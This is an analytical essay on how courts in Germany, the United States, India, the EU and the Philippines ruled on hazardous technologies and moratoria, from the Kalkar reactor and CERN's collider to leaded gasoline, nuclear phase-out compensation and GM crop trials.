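Such guesses have differed widely for Golden Rice. Its inventors announced the first version in 2000. In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to let farmers grow it commercially, but a court there later stopped them. Meanwhile, vitamin A deficiency continued to blind and kill children in poor countries.

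The agricultural economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (2014) that a decade of delay in approving Golden Rice had led to the loss of at least 1.4 million years of life in India. They also calculated that the delay made sense only if Indian authorities believed approval would cost about $200 million a year. Wesseler and Zilberman saw no evidence of harm on that scale.

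Estimates of Golden Rice's benefit depend heavily on how many people would eat it and how much of its vitamin A precursor would survive storage and cooking. Alexander Stein, H.P.S. Sachdev and Matin Qaim (2006) estimated that vitamin A deficiency cost India 2.3 million years of healthy life annually. Golden Rice would prevent almost 60% of that loss under their optimistic assumptions and less than 10% under their pessimistic ones.

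Critics also question whether regulation and protest caused the delay. The first version of the rice contained little of the precursor, and scientists announced a much richer one only in 2005. Plant breeders then had to transfer the trait into varieties that local farmers would want to grow. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that the rice was late mainly because breeders had not yet matched the yields of existing varieties. Ingo Potrykus, one of the inventors, however, blames regulation for most of the delay.

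Both may be partly right, because strict rules on field trials also slow down breeding. But a moratorium causes only the losses that occur during the time it adds. If breeders could not have produced a competitive variety before the mid-2010s under any rules, caution did not cause most of the 1.4 million lost years of life that Wesseler and Zilberman counted.

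## Courts that let a hazardous technology go ahead

People who fear a technology can ask a court to stop it after legislators or regulators have allowed it. Judges in Germany, the United States and India have mostly let such projects continue, often with conditions. Unlike most politicians, these judges had to explain in writing how much evidence of danger they required and who should assess it.

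### The breeder reactor at Kalkar

In December 1972 the state of North Rhine-Westphalia issued the first construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. A fast breeder turns a common form of uranium into plutonium, which can fuel other reactors but can also be used in nuclear weapons. A farmer living about a kilometer from the site sued to have the permit revoked. He lost in the first court, but in 1977 the appeal court asked Germany's Federal Constitutional Court whether the Atomic Energy Act could lawfully allow breeders.

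According to the full judgment, the farmer said a serious accident could cause more than 40,000 cases of lung cancer and 10,000 of bone cancer. He also feared that if the prototype succeeded, Germany might have 120 breeder reactors and about 2,000 tonnes of plutonium by 2025. Five kilograms were enough for a bomb like the one dropped on Nagasaki, he said, and the police would have to watch the workers and their families to prevent theft.

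The federal government replied that Germany's ordinary reactors, including those under construction, would produce about 3,600 kilograms of usable plutonium a year anyway, about as much as Kalkar's whole fuel cycle would contain. The government thought terrorists had no practical chance of making a bomb from the plutonium. The company building the reactor stressed that Kalkar was an experiment, on which it had already spent about 1.2 billion marks.

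Both sides agreed that plutonium was deadly but disagreed about how likely an accident or a theft was. No witness could have settled the dispute, because it concerned an industry that did not yet exist.

In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld the Atomic Energy Act. The court held that the decision to use nuclear power affects citizens so deeply that only parliament may make it, and that parliament had done so by passing the Act. Officials could then determine what counted as safe enough.

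The judges also considered the constitutional right to life and physical integrity. German courts read this right as requiring the state to refrain from harming people and to protect them from dangers that others create. Because a nuclear accident could be so severe, the judges held that even a remote probability of one triggered this duty to protect.

The Act met the duty by allowing a licence only if the operator took every precaution necessary in the light of current science and technology. German legislators also used two weaker standards. If a statute refers to generally recognized technical rules, officials need only find out what most practicing engineers accept, which may be out of date. If it refers to the state of the art, officials can require newer methods that most engineers have not yet adopted. Under the nuclear standard, officials must refuse the licence if engineers cannot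 yet build a precaution that is necessary according to the latest science.

If new research showed that leaking sodium, the breeder's coolant, could weaken a wall that everyone had thought safe, the operator would need a better wall to get its next permit, even if no other plant had one. The judges preferred this open-ended wording to fixed limits, which would have kept safety standards where they stood when parliament wrote them.

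### Residual risk

Even the best precautions leave some chance of disaster, but the judges said that demanding absolute certainty would misunderstand the limits of human knowledge and rule out almost every technology. Officials could license a plant once science and technology gave them grounds to treat a catastrophe as practically excluded, a threshold the judges called practical reason. The remaining uncertainty, which German lawyers call residual risk, was inescapable, and all citizens had to bear it as a burden of living in society.

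The Federal Constitutional Court required the probability of an accident to be as low as possible, and lower still for more serious harm, but it gave no figures. If a society accepted a one-in-a-million chance of an accident that killed 1,000 people, a strictly proportional rule would allow only a one-in-eight-trillion chance of an accident that killed eight billion. No engineer could demonstrate a probability that small. For the worst disasters, officials therefore have to rely on a convincing but possibly wrong explanation of why the accident cannot happen.

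The idea that all citizens share the burden is also less fair than it sounds, because the farmer would have faced far more danger than somebody in Munich for the same electricity, and his Dutch neighbors could not vote in German elections.

The judges said the constitution could oblige parliament to reconsider its decision if unforeseen developments cast doubt on it. Kalkar was a prototype breeder reactor, and parliament would not decide whether to use breeders industrially until the 1990s at the earliest. The judges wrote that "only the future will show" whether the choice was useful or harmful, and that they had no legal criteria for replacing the politicians' assessment with their own.

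Politicians did reconsider. Four months after the ruling, the German parliament had the Kalkar prototype on its agenda, along with a motion from the governing parties for a commission of inquiry (Bundestag, 1978). Builders finished the reactor in the mid-1980s, but the state government refused the remaining permits, and the project ended in 1991 without producing any electricity. The judges had been right that building a prototype left the larger choice open, but the unused reactor had cost about seven billion marks.

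### Residual risk after Fukushima

The legal scholar Robert Rybski writes that the idea of residual risk has been controversial but the court has applied it consistently. The idea became harder to defend in 2011, when the Fukushima disaster showed that a rich, technically advanced country could have the kind of accident engineers had regarded as practically excluded.

In the most useful criticism, *A Farewell to Residual Risk*, the legal scholar Jens Kersten (2012) accepts that parliament could lawfully speed up Germany's nuclear exit after the accident. The government's ethics commission had admitted that only people's perception of the danger from German reactors had changed. But the Kalkar ruling allowed parliament to reassess a known danger after seeing what an accident was like.

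Kersten's objection is political. Parliament promised "absolute priority" for nuclear safety while letting the last reactors run until the end of 2022. He thinks the phrase removed the residual risk from the debate, although the public still had to bear it. The government had also asked two expert groups for advice, and it used the ethics commission's report to justify leaving nuclear power and the other report, which found German plants robust, to justify taking more than ten years to leave. Kersten blames the state, which had identified itself with nuclear power for almost fifty years and could not regulate it with detachment.

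He is right that politicians should say openly which risks they are asking people to accept. But keeping the reactors for another decade was not necessarily a mistake, given the deaths from coal pollution after the early closures. His account also shows how much freedom the doctrine gives politicians. Parliament could accept the danger of nuclear power in 1978 and reject it in 2011 under the same constitutional standard, and the court largely upheld the exit in 2016.

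### A lawsuit to save the Earth

After Kalkar, where everyone agreed that the hazard existed, the same court heard a case about one that most scientists considered imaginary. The Large Hadron Collider, a machine in a 27-kilometer tunnel near Geneva, smashes protons together at almost the speed of light. Some physical theories allowed that the collisions might create microscopic black holes. A German woman living in Zurich feared that one would grow and swallow the Earth, perhaps within five years.

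The plaintiff could not easily sue the collider's owner, the European research organization CERN, because it has immunity from national courts. Instead, she asked German courts to make the government, one of CERN's 20 members, press for a limit on the collider's energy until experiments had disproved the danger. CERN's safety assessment group had already examined black holes and several other hypothetical dangers and found no risk (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008).

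The order of the Federal Constitutional Court (2010) summarizes why most physicists were unworried. The collider might not produce black holes at all. If it did, Stephen Hawking's theory predicted that they should evaporate at once. Even if Hawking was wrong, cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions in the atmosphere without harm since long before humans existed. Finally, very dense stars such as white dwarfs and neutron stars would not exist if microscopic black holes could destroy them.

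The last argument fills a gap in the one before it. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would probably pass through the Earth, while one made in the collider might move slowly enough to stay. Dense stars should stop even the fast ones, and astronomers can see that these stars have survived for a very long time.

In February 2010 a chamber of the court refused to hear the woman's complaint. It accepted that she could not wait for the lower courts, because the collider would reach the energy she feared before they finished. But she had been "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about," as quoted in *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010).

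The judges rejected her case, but not because doomsday was unlikely. They repeated the rule that the worse the possible harm, the less probable it has to be for protection to be required, and added that scientists must be able to treat an apocalyptic result of research as practically excluded. If experts are seriously discussing a comprehensible way in which a catastrophe could happen, or cannot fully rule one out, the state must take suitable precautions. If the state is taking part in the dangerous activity, it must withdraw.

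This rule could be demanding. If a respected group of physicists had published a detailed calculation and claimed that stable black holes were likely and that the argument about dense stars contained an error, the rule might have required Germany to withdraw its support until somebody answered them. Supporters of a moratorium could find a good deal to use in the order, even though the woman lost.

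To get that far, however, a complainant has to present a warning of some quality:

- It must explain how the activity could lead to the harm, in a way that others can check independently.
- It must answer the evidence against it, at the level of argument usual in the field.
- Its supporting assumptions must not contradict established knowledge.
- It cannot rest on a general distrust of physics or on the fact that nobody has disproved it.

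The woman relied partly on ideas such as an "atto-quasar," which by her own account nobody had published or worked out in detail. The judges said that the size of the feared disaster did not excuse her from explaining how it could happen, because otherwise anybody could stop any research project by inventing a disaster. They contrasted her case with Kalkar, where nobody had doubted that deadly radiation existed and the only question was whether engineers could control it.

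The test for warnings seems right to me, but the order is less clear about serious disagreement among experts. It requires precautions when experts cannot fully exclude a catastrophe, yet it also says that a theoretical minority view does not become an objective doubt merely because the majority cannot refute it. Officials have to weigh the two sides, and judges check only that they have done so responsibly. A coherent warning from a small minority of scientists could therefore still fail if the government preferred the majority view.

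### Who judges the experts?

In a similar suit filed earlier, in March 2008, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt American work on the collider until the government had reviewed its safety. Ashley Tan, on a law review's blog, describes Wagner as a nuclear physicist and former nuclear safety officer. In 1999 he had sued over a smaller collider in New York State. He worried about black holes and also about strangelets, hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into a dense lump.

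The judge dismissed *Sancho v. Department of Energy* without ruling on whether the Large Hadron Collider was dangerous. American environmental law requires a review before any major federal action, and she found that the collider did not qualify because the United States had paid less than a tenth of the construction cost and did not control the machine. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in August 2010, ruling that Wagner, one of the plaintiffs, could not sue because a "speculative fear of future harm" is not an injury. It added that the lack of an environmental review would not cause the harm he feared, the destruction of the Earth.

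This reasoning is correct as a reading of the statute. But CERN is immune from suits in its member states, and American judges could not control it, so it is hard to see which court could have stopped the machine if the danger had been real.

*Law and the end of the world* (Cartlidge, 2010), an article in *Physics World*, reports that the American lawyer Eric Johnson thinks courts must be ready to halt potentially catastrophic physics experiments. Johnson had argued in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) that judges can examine how the experts reached their conclusion, without having to learn particle physics or believe whatever physicists tell them. He suggested that judges ask whether the underlying theory is well established, whether the calculations might contain mistakes, whether the people vouching for safety had been too trusting, and whether they had an interest in the answer.

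CERN's 2003 safety report on the Large Hadron Collider relied on the argument that any black holes it produced would evaporate. CERN's physicists developed a further argument, based on the survival of dense stars, only after others had questioned whether evaporation was certain. All five members of the group that wrote the 2008 safety report listed CERN's theory division as their address, although one was normally based in Moscow. CERN had outside scientists check the report, but most people able to check it also wanted results from the collider.

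Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued in *Probing the Improbable* that when a safety argument gives an extremely small probability of disaster, the chance that the argument itself is wrong may matter more. Suppose one such argument in 1,000 contains a serious mistake, and that when it does, the experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The total chance is then at least one in a billion, however small the argument's own estimate. With seven billion people alive in 2010, a one-in-a-billion chance would have meant seven expected deaths.

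Several independent arguments reduce this problem, just as several independent pumps make a reactor safer. A judge could usefully ask whether the arguments about evaporation and dense stars were independent or came from the same people making the same assumptions.

Johnson's approach is more demanding than the German court's and more practical than asking a judge to decide the physics, but it does not tell a judge when to stop an experiment. Experts nearly always have some interest in their field, so a judge who treated that as sufficient grounds for an injunction would halt most large experiments. Their interest is a good reason to require an outside review before anyone switches the machine on, but a weak reason for a permanent ban.

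The collider began smashing protons together at much higher energies at the end of March 2010, and nobody has detected a black hole. That is only weak evidence that the courts were right, because such a disaster would be very rare.

### How much evidence of harm?

Other judges have dealt with substances that were known to be hazardous but whose effects at low doses were unknown. The Reserve Mining Company dumped about 67,000 tons of waste rock a day into Lake Superior from its iron-ore plant in Minnesota. Fibers from the waste, similar to asbestos, turned up in the drinking water of Duluth and other towns. Workers who inhaled large amounts of asbestos had high rates of cancer, but researchers did not know how swallowing much smaller amounts affected people.

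In April 1974 a federal judge ordered the plant to stop at once. An appeals court suspended his order within two days and explained why in *Reserve Mining Co. v. EPA* (1975). The judges could not say that harm was more likely than not. Tests on tissue from deceased long-term Duluth residents had found virtually no fibers from the plant. But the pollution raised a "reasonable medical concern for the public health," and the judges held that a potential danger was enough under the water pollution statute, which applied to discharges "endangering" health.

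The judges ordered the company to clean up but gave it a reasonable time to move its waste to land. Closing the plant immediately would have put about 3,000 people out of work, and they thought the evidence of danger was too uncertain to justify that. They would have let the government act faster if the danger had proved imminent.

This is a good solution when a harm builds up slowly and a cleaner method exists, but it also depends on the deadline. Because the company and the state argued over where to put the waste, the dumping ended only in 1980, five years after the ruling. Later studies found no clear rise in cancer from the water in Duluth, so the delay probably did little damage. The judges could not have known that, and the same delay would have been much worse with a more dangerous fiber.

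The US Supreme Court set a stricter test for regulators in 1980, in a case about benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukemia at high doses. The federal workplace safety agency had cut the permitted level in the air from ten parts per million to one. It had little evidence about the danger at such low levels, but it assumed that no dose of a carcinogen is safe and so chose the lowest level it thought industry could achieve.

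The Court struck down the new limit by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the five justices in the majority, said the agency first had to show that the old limit left a significant risk. He wrote that a workplace can be safe without being free of risk, just as people regard driving as safe enough. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a glass of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, he wrote, but a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-1,000 chance of dying from regularly breathing gasoline vapors significant and act to reduce it.

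Stevens allowed the agency to rely on reputable evidence and cautious assumptions rather than scientific certainty, so long as it estimated the risk. Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in dissent that this requirement left workers to bear the uncertainty, since the old limit stayed in force while the agency looked for better data. The agency did not restore the limit of one part per million until 1987, this time with an estimate of the risk.

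In *Reserve Mining*, the judges ordered the company to change its methods before anyone had proved harm, while in the benzene case the majority let industry carry on until the agency proved it. The rulings differ partly because the statutes are worded differently. Both approaches can work for a danger that kills people at a measurable rate. Stevens's test in the benzene case is much harder to meet for a catastrophe that has never happened, so it would usually allow an activity that might cause one to continue.

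### Fears about engineered life and nuclear waste

In the same summer, the Supreme Court heard more speculative warnings. Ananda Chakrabarty, a scientist at General Electric, had developed a bacterium that could break down several components of crude oil, and he wanted to patent it. Opponents told the Court that genetic research might spread pollution and disease, reduce genetic diversity and lower the value placed on human life. They cited prominent scientists, and the debate over recombinant DNA was still recent.

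In *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* (1980), the US Supreme Court voted five to four to allow a patent on a genetically engineered bacterium. Chief Justice Warren Burger called the warnings about genetic research a "gruesome parade of horribles" but did not say they were false. He thought that refusing a patent would not stop the research, since scientists had been doing it without knowing whether they could patent the results. A refusal could only slow the work by making it less profitable. He said Congress should weigh the dangers against the benefits, because that was a policy choice.

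Burger was right that patent law is a poor tool for controlling a hazard. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, but it doesn't give the owner permission to release a bacterium into the sea. But he may have dismissed the effect of money too quickly. The decision encouraged investors to back biotechnology companies, and slower research might have given regulators more time. His answer also depends on Congress taking up the question, and Congress had already considered and dropped several bills on recombinant DNA.

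In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court considered whether the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could tell its licensing boards to assume that permanently buried nuclear waste would release nothing harmful into the environment. No permanent burial site existed, and an appeals court had found that the Commission did not take proper account of the uncertainty.

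The Supreme Court reversed that ruling without dissent. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's main reasons were that the Commission had openly discussed the uncertainty, that it had made up for its optimism about burial with pessimistic assumptions elsewhere, and that the rule was used only to estimate one part of a plant's environmental effects. When an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science," she wrote, judges should generally be at their most deferential.

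The judges checked the agency least closely where it knew least, which is the opposite of what a supporter of precaution might expect. O'Connor's reason was practical, since judges know even less. Her approach is sensible when an agency is independent and candid about what it doesn't know. If Japanese judges had followed it before 2011, they would have deferred to a regulator that belonged to the ministry promoting nuclear power. The United States still has no permanent site for the waste from its nuclear power plants, so nobody has been able to test the Commission's assumption.

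### Restarting a chemical plant in Delhi

India's Supreme Court involved itself much more in running a plant than any of these courts did. On 4 December 1985, oleum, a fuming form of sulfuric acid, leaked from a Delhi factory owned by the large Indian company Shriram. Many people fell ill, and a lawyer reportedly died. A year earlier, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal had killed thousands. M.C. Mehta, an environmental lawyer, had asked the Court to close Shriram's factory before the leak, and officials shut its chlorine plant afterward.

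In February 1986 the Court had to decide whether Shriram's chlorine plant could restart. Several expert committees had inspected the plant and agreed that better equipment and management could make a chlorine leak less likely but could not remove the danger to the crowded neighborhoods nearby. If it stayed closed, however, about 4,000 people would lose their jobs, and Delhi used its chlorine to purify the city's drinking water.

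Chief Justice P.N. Bhagwati let the Shriram plant reopen temporarily. He wrote that a policy of having no hazardous industries would mean "the end of all progress and development." But as conditions of reopening, the company had to make a named operator responsible for each safety device, train its workers, give them a say in safety, and install loudspeakers to warn the neighbors. Government inspectors would visit every week, and a committee of experts appointed by the Court would check that the company complied. The Court also wanted the government to eventually move such plants away from crowded areas.

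The Court required Shriram to deposit two million rupees for people the oleum had injured and to provide a bank guarantee of 1.5 million rupees, which could be drawn on if chlorine escaped and hurt anyone within three years. Its order combined a licence, safety rules and advance security for victims. But the sums were small. The guarantee, worth a little over $100,000 at the time, would have covered little of the harm from an accident even a hundredth as bad as Bhopal.

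In December 1986 the Court turned to liability. English law had long made people strictly liable when something dangerous escaped from their land, with exceptions for events such as natural disasters and sabotage. Bhagwati thought this nineteenth-century rule, with its exceptions, was unsuitable for modern industry. He held that a company running a hazardous business for profit must pay for any harm an accident causes, without exception, and that a larger and richer company should pay more so that the payment deters it.

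Tying damages to a company's wealth makes large firms more careful, but it does not solve the problem of small firms that cannot pay. It also departs from the usual principle that damages should match the harm. The Court did not order Shriram to pay anyone under the new rule, and left the victims to sue in the lower courts. For this reason, some Indian judges later doubted that the rule was binding, until the Supreme Court confirmed it in 1996.

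### What these judges had in common

The judges in these cases usually left others to decide whether a technology was safe. They required a credible account of the danger, then asked whether the people responsible had considered the evidence and kept within the law. If they had, the activity usually went ahead, and the public was protected by the conditions attached to it and the chance to change them later. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Duke Power*, when it relied on Congress to act after a disaster whose damages exceeded the liability cap.

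This method works best if someone can correct a mistake. The state of North Rhine-Westphalia could refuse to let Kalkar operate, Reserve Mining could move its waste, and the Delhi court could shut Shriram's plant again. Nobody could have corrected the mistake if a collider had destroyed the Earth. The German judges partly allowed for this by requiring scientific evidence that practically ruled out an apocalypse, but they let the government decide whether the evidence did so. That makes the independence of the government's advisers very important, and Kersten doubts it for reactors, as Johnson does for colliders.

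These rulings also do not show that continuing was the better policy. Most of the judges were deciding whether officials had the power to allow something, and officials may use a lawful power badly. If judges should not replace parliament's assessment when it chooses to build a reactor, the same reasoning can also protect its decision to close one.

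## Courts that upheld, ordered or struck down a halt

Courts have mostly let governments stop hazardous technologies, just as they have let governments go ahead with them. In the United States and Europe, judges have upheld restrictions on leaded gasoline, farm antibiotics and nuclear reactors, even without proof that the technology was doing harm. Less often, they have ordered a halt that officials opposed, or ruled that a halt imposed by officials was unlawful.

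### Leaded gasoline and farm antibiotics

American refiners had been adding lead to gasoline since 1923 to make engines more efficient, and by the early 1970s about 90% of the country's gasoline contained it. Everyone agreed that lead was poisonous in high concentrations and that about 90% of the lead in the air came from cars. But people also took in lead from food and old paint, and the manufacturers said nobody had shown that lead from cars made anyone ill. In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to cut the average lead content to half a gram per gallon over five years.

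The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency act against a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger" public health. In December 1974 a three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to strike down the agency's rule on lead in gasoline. According to the summary in the Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), the majority wanted factual support for the claims that cars added a measurable amount of lead to people's bodies and that this amount was a significant health hazard to a substantial part of the population.

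In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the full D.C. Circuit reheard the case and upheld the agency's limits on lead in gasoline by five votes to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright reasoned that a hurricane can endanger a town and still leave it unharmed, so a law against danger must let officials act before any harm occurs. He also refused to require that the harm be probable, because danger depends on severity as well as likelihood. If danger is simply likelihood multiplied by severity, a 1% chance of poisoning a million people is as serious as a 50% chance of poisoning 20,000, since each means 10,000 victims on average.

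Wright explained why better proof was not available. Lead might take a lifetime to do its damage, and people had breathed it at then-current levels for 20 years at most. Researchers could not find an unexposed population for comparison, and they could not ethically poison volunteers. The EPA could therefore draw conclusions from incomplete data, though not from "hunches or wild guesses."

The manufacturers also argued that officials could regulate lead from gasoline only if it was dangerous by itself. Wright replied with an example in which air and food each add 30 micrograms of lead to every 100 grams of blood. Neither amount would be dangerous alone, but the combined 60 micrograms would be, so the manufacturers' test would prevent officials from regulating either source.

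The EPA had ordered a gradual reduction in lead, which Wright counted in the agency's favor. To ban lead altogether, the agency would first have had to find that its replacement would not be just as dangerous. Congress had thus required officials to consider countervailing risks 25 years before Graham and Wiener's book, but only before imposing a ban.

Later evidence supported the EPA. Americans' average blood lead level fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980 as they burned less leaded gasoline, and researchers have since found damage in children at levels the judges had considered harmless.

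Wright's formula sets no lower limit on probability, so officials could use it to act on a tiny chance of a large enough disaster. European judges were more explicit about the minimum evidence officials needed. In December 1998 European Union governments banned the use of four antibiotics in feed to make animals grow faster. One was virginiamycin, which only Pfizer made. Bacteria in farm animals might become resistant to it and pass that resistance to bacteria that infect people, which might leave doctors unable to use related medicines. The Union's scientific committee had advised that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had asked for the ban.

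Pfizer sued and asked for the ban to be suspended in the meantime. The Court of First Instance (1999) refused, because economic interests could not outweigh the protection of public health. It then upheld the ban itself in *Pfizer Animal Health / Consejo* (2002). According to its press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), officials may not base a precautionary measure on mere conjecture or demand "zero risk." They may act without conclusive proof if the scientific data available at the time adequately support the claim of danger. Scientists assess the risk, and politicians then decide how much of it the public should accept.

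The governments could reject their scientific committee's advice only if they gave reasons of comparable scientific quality. I think this is the most useful part of the judgment, because it stops politicians from ignoring experts without giving a single committee a veto. It works less well if politicians can always find a study that suits them, and judges are poorly placed to notice when this happens.

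The 1998 regulation required the European Commission to review the ban by the end of 2000. In 2003 the Union made the ban permanent and extended it, from 2006, to all antibiotics used to promote growth.

### California's moratorium on reactors

In 1976 California passed a law that halted approval of new nuclear plants until a state commission could find that the federal government had approved a demonstrated way to dispose of highly radioactive waste. Pacific Gas & Electric, a large utility, challenged the law. The utility had a strong argument because Congress had reserved decisions about radiation safety for the federal government.

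The US Supreme Court upheld California's nuclear moratorium in 1983 without dissent. The justices said that a state could not stop reactors because it thought them unsafe, but that states had always decided which power plants they needed and what electricity should cost. California said its concern was economic, because reactors might have to close if waste piled up with nowhere to go, and customers would pay for it. The justices accepted this explanation and declined to look for the state's real motive.

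The justices therefore did not consider how dangerous the waste was. Less than seven weeks later, in *Baltimore Gas*, the same justices let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission assume that buried waste would release nothing. Under the two rulings, California could refuse new reactors because nobody had shown how to dispose of the waste, while the Commission could license reactors elsewhere on the assumption that a disposal method would be found.

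California set a clear condition for ending its halt, and anyone could check whether it had been met. But the utilities could not meet it, because only the federal government could approve a method of waste disposal. Half a century later there is still no permanent site for the waste, so the condition has worked much like a ban.

### Germany's nuclear exit

Germany's parliament first decided to phase out nuclear power in 2002. It gave each reactor an electricity allowance equal to about 32 years of operation in all, and companies could transfer unused allowances from older reactors to newer ones. In late 2010, three months before the Fukushima disaster, a new governing coalition raised the allowances by enough for another 12 years per reactor on average.

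The federal government responded with a moratorium, which *The Rise and Fall of Nuclear Energy Use in Germany* (Winter, 2013) describes as a three-month safety check of every plant. The seven oldest reactors had to shut down, and an eighth, already out of service, had to stay shut. That summer parliament closed all eight permanently, canceled the extra electricity allowances and set closing dates for the other nine.

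E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall, three of the four companies that ran the reactors, complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. They said parliament had behaved irrationally by judging the reactors safe enough for another 12 years and then changing its mind within months, although nobody had discovered a new danger.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* accepted that Fukushima had revealed nothing new about German reactors, but held that parliament could speed up the exit from nuclear power "even without any new findings as to dangers." As in the Kalkar ruling, the judges left politicians to decide how much nuclear risk to accept, and they added that politicians may consider what the public will tolerate. An event that only makes people more aware of a known danger can therefore be reason enough to act.

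The judges held that parliament needs weighty reasons based on a realistic danger, not fear alone, to impose a serious restriction. A change in public values will often not justify a sudden reversal that destroys protected investments. Restricting nuclear power was justified because its dangers were real, even if unlikely.

Reactors just across the border still exposed Germans to some danger, but this did not make the law invalid either, because it only had to reduce the risk at home. This is reasonable for reactors, since closing each one removes some risk. If a technology could cause a global catastrophe from any country, a national halt might be just as lawful but protect almost nobody.

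The three-month moratorium fared worse in court than the permanent exit. RWE challenged the order to shut its Biblis plant, and in 2013 the highest administrative court in the state of Hesse ruled the order unlawful. Officials had not given RWE a hearing or established the kind of danger that the Atomic Energy Act requires for shutting a licensed plant. Parliament did not have to show such a danger, and could close the reactors permanently on the same evidence because the country had changed its mind.

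### Paying the companies that have to stop

German law requires compensation for an expropriation. The constitutional court held that the state expropriates property only when it acquires the property for itself or for someone else, so closing a reactor is not an expropriation. A law that restricts how owners use their property usually creates no right to compensation, even if the property loses nearly all its value. The state has to pay only when the burden would otherwise be unreasonable.

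| What the companies lost | Did the state have to make up for it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The electricity added in 2010 | No | It was a political gift, and the companies had only a few months to rely on it |
| Electricity from 2002 that RWE and Vattenfall could no longer produce | Yes, with money, longer operation or another settlement | Parliament had promised it to make the original exit fair, and competitors could use all of theirs |
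| Investments made between October 2010 and March 2011 because of the extension | Yes, with money or longer operation | Parliament had encouraged them |

The companies' largest loss by far was the 2010 extension. The electricity that RWE and Vattenfall were allotted in 2002 but could not generate amounted to about eight and a half years of one reactor's output, out of some 262 such years for the whole industry. Parliament could have let them generate it, as promised, with very little additional risk.

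Vattenfall's shortfall arose mainly because parliament had closed the company's Krümmel reactor in 2011 while letting an older E.ON reactor keep running. Reactors of Krümmel's type had more reported incidents than others, but nobody had identified a specific defect at Krümmel. Although parliament could close every reactor without new evidence, the judges held that it needed evidence to treat one worse than the rest, and that the incident statistics were not enough.

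Most of RWE's unused electricity came from Mülheim-Kärlich, one of the few German plants that opponents had defeated in court. Judges had quashed several of its permits, partly because officials had disregarded the danger of earthquakes. By then the plant was already running, and its operator threatened to claim compensation from the state that had issued the unlawful permits. Their settlement let the operator produce the plant's share of electricity at its other reactors. Winter calls this a Pyrrhic victory for the opponents, because closing one reactor extended the lives of others. In 2016 the constitutional judges gave that share particularly strong protection because the company had given up a legal claim to get it.

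The judges told parliament to fix the law by June 2018. Parliament passed an amendment that offered up to €1 billion in compensation, according to World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout*, but it never took effect. It could do so only if the European Commission approved it or gave a binding statement that it needed no approval, and German officials had relied on a non-binding letter. In *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020), the Federal Constitutional Court added that the compensation would have been inadequate anyway, because to qualify, companies had to try to sell their unused electricity to competitors without knowing which terms they would have to accept.

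In March 2021 the German government agreed to pay energy companies €2.4 billion, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany agrees to pay energy companies over 2 billion euros*. Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, and EnBW and E.ON much smaller sums. The companies withdrew their lawsuits. Swedish state-owned Vattenfall also dropped a claim for several billion euros before an arbitration tribunal in Washington. DW had reported that case as still pending after the 2020 ruling.

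The companies had reportedly wanted €19 billion in 2016, according to Clean Energy Wire's *German utilities eligible for “adequate” nuclear exit compensation* (2016), and the settlement was about an eighth of that. It was also below the lowest estimate of what the closures cost society in a single year. Compensation is therefore a poor guide to the cost of a halt, because it covers owners' losses but excludes most of the public's.

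The German government had to pay mainly where it had made a promise. Under this reasoning, a developer that had built data centers relying on a recent statute that promised years of undisturbed operation would have a much better claim to compensation than one that had guessed the law would not change. A firm guarantee attracts investment in a new technology but makes a later halt more expensive. Officials who suspect they may have to stop a technology would do better to say so when they first permit it.

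American judges have been reluctant to make governments pay for temporary halts. In 2002 the Supreme Court considered whether landowners around Lake Tahoe were owed compensation for two moratoria that had stopped construction for a total of 32 months while planners worked out how to protect the lake's water. Justice Stevens, writing for six of the nine justices, refused to treat every temporary halt as a taking of property, because officials who had to pay for each one might rush their decisions or give up planning. He suggested that judges should be more skeptical of a moratorium that lasts over a year. A moratorium on a technology could easily last longer, and a company's equipment, unlike land, may be obsolete when it ends.

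### Halts that judges imposed

In 1983 NIH gave scientists at the University of California permission to spray potato plants with bacteria engineered to protect crops from frost. The scientists had removed the bacterium's gene for a protein that helps ice form. The spraying would have been one of the first deliberate releases of an engineered organism. The Foundation on Economic Trends, led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin, sued, and in May 1984 a federal judge stopped both the experiment and all further NIH approvals of such releases.

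Judge Wright, who had written the lead decision, also wrote the appeals court's 1985 ruling in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler*. He kept the halt on the potato experiment because NIH had not properly considered whether the bacteria might spread beyond the field. But he lifted the wider halt on other experiments because NIH might review the next one properly. He did not decide whether the bacteria were dangerous. The opponents only had to show that NIH had skipped a required step, and NIH could end the halt by completing it.

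The first sprayings took place in April 1987, after EPA review. Vandals pulled up some of the plants, but monitoring found no sign that the bacteria did any harm. The company that sprayed first, on a strawberry patch, had earlier been fined by the EPA for testing the bacteria on trees on its roof without permission. The injunction did not prevent the rooftop test, because it applied to approvals by NIH and the company was privately funded.

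The Philippine Supreme Court went much further in December 2015, when it permanently stopped field trials of Bt eggplant, which carries a bacterial gene that makes it poisonous to certain insects. Greenpeace and others had challenged the trials under rules the court adopted in 2010. Under those rules, if judges cannot be certain that an activity harms the environment, they must give the benefit of the doubt to the people's right to a healthy environment. The court also struck down the government's regulations on modified crops and suspended all new applications, including those for imports, until officials wrote better regulations.

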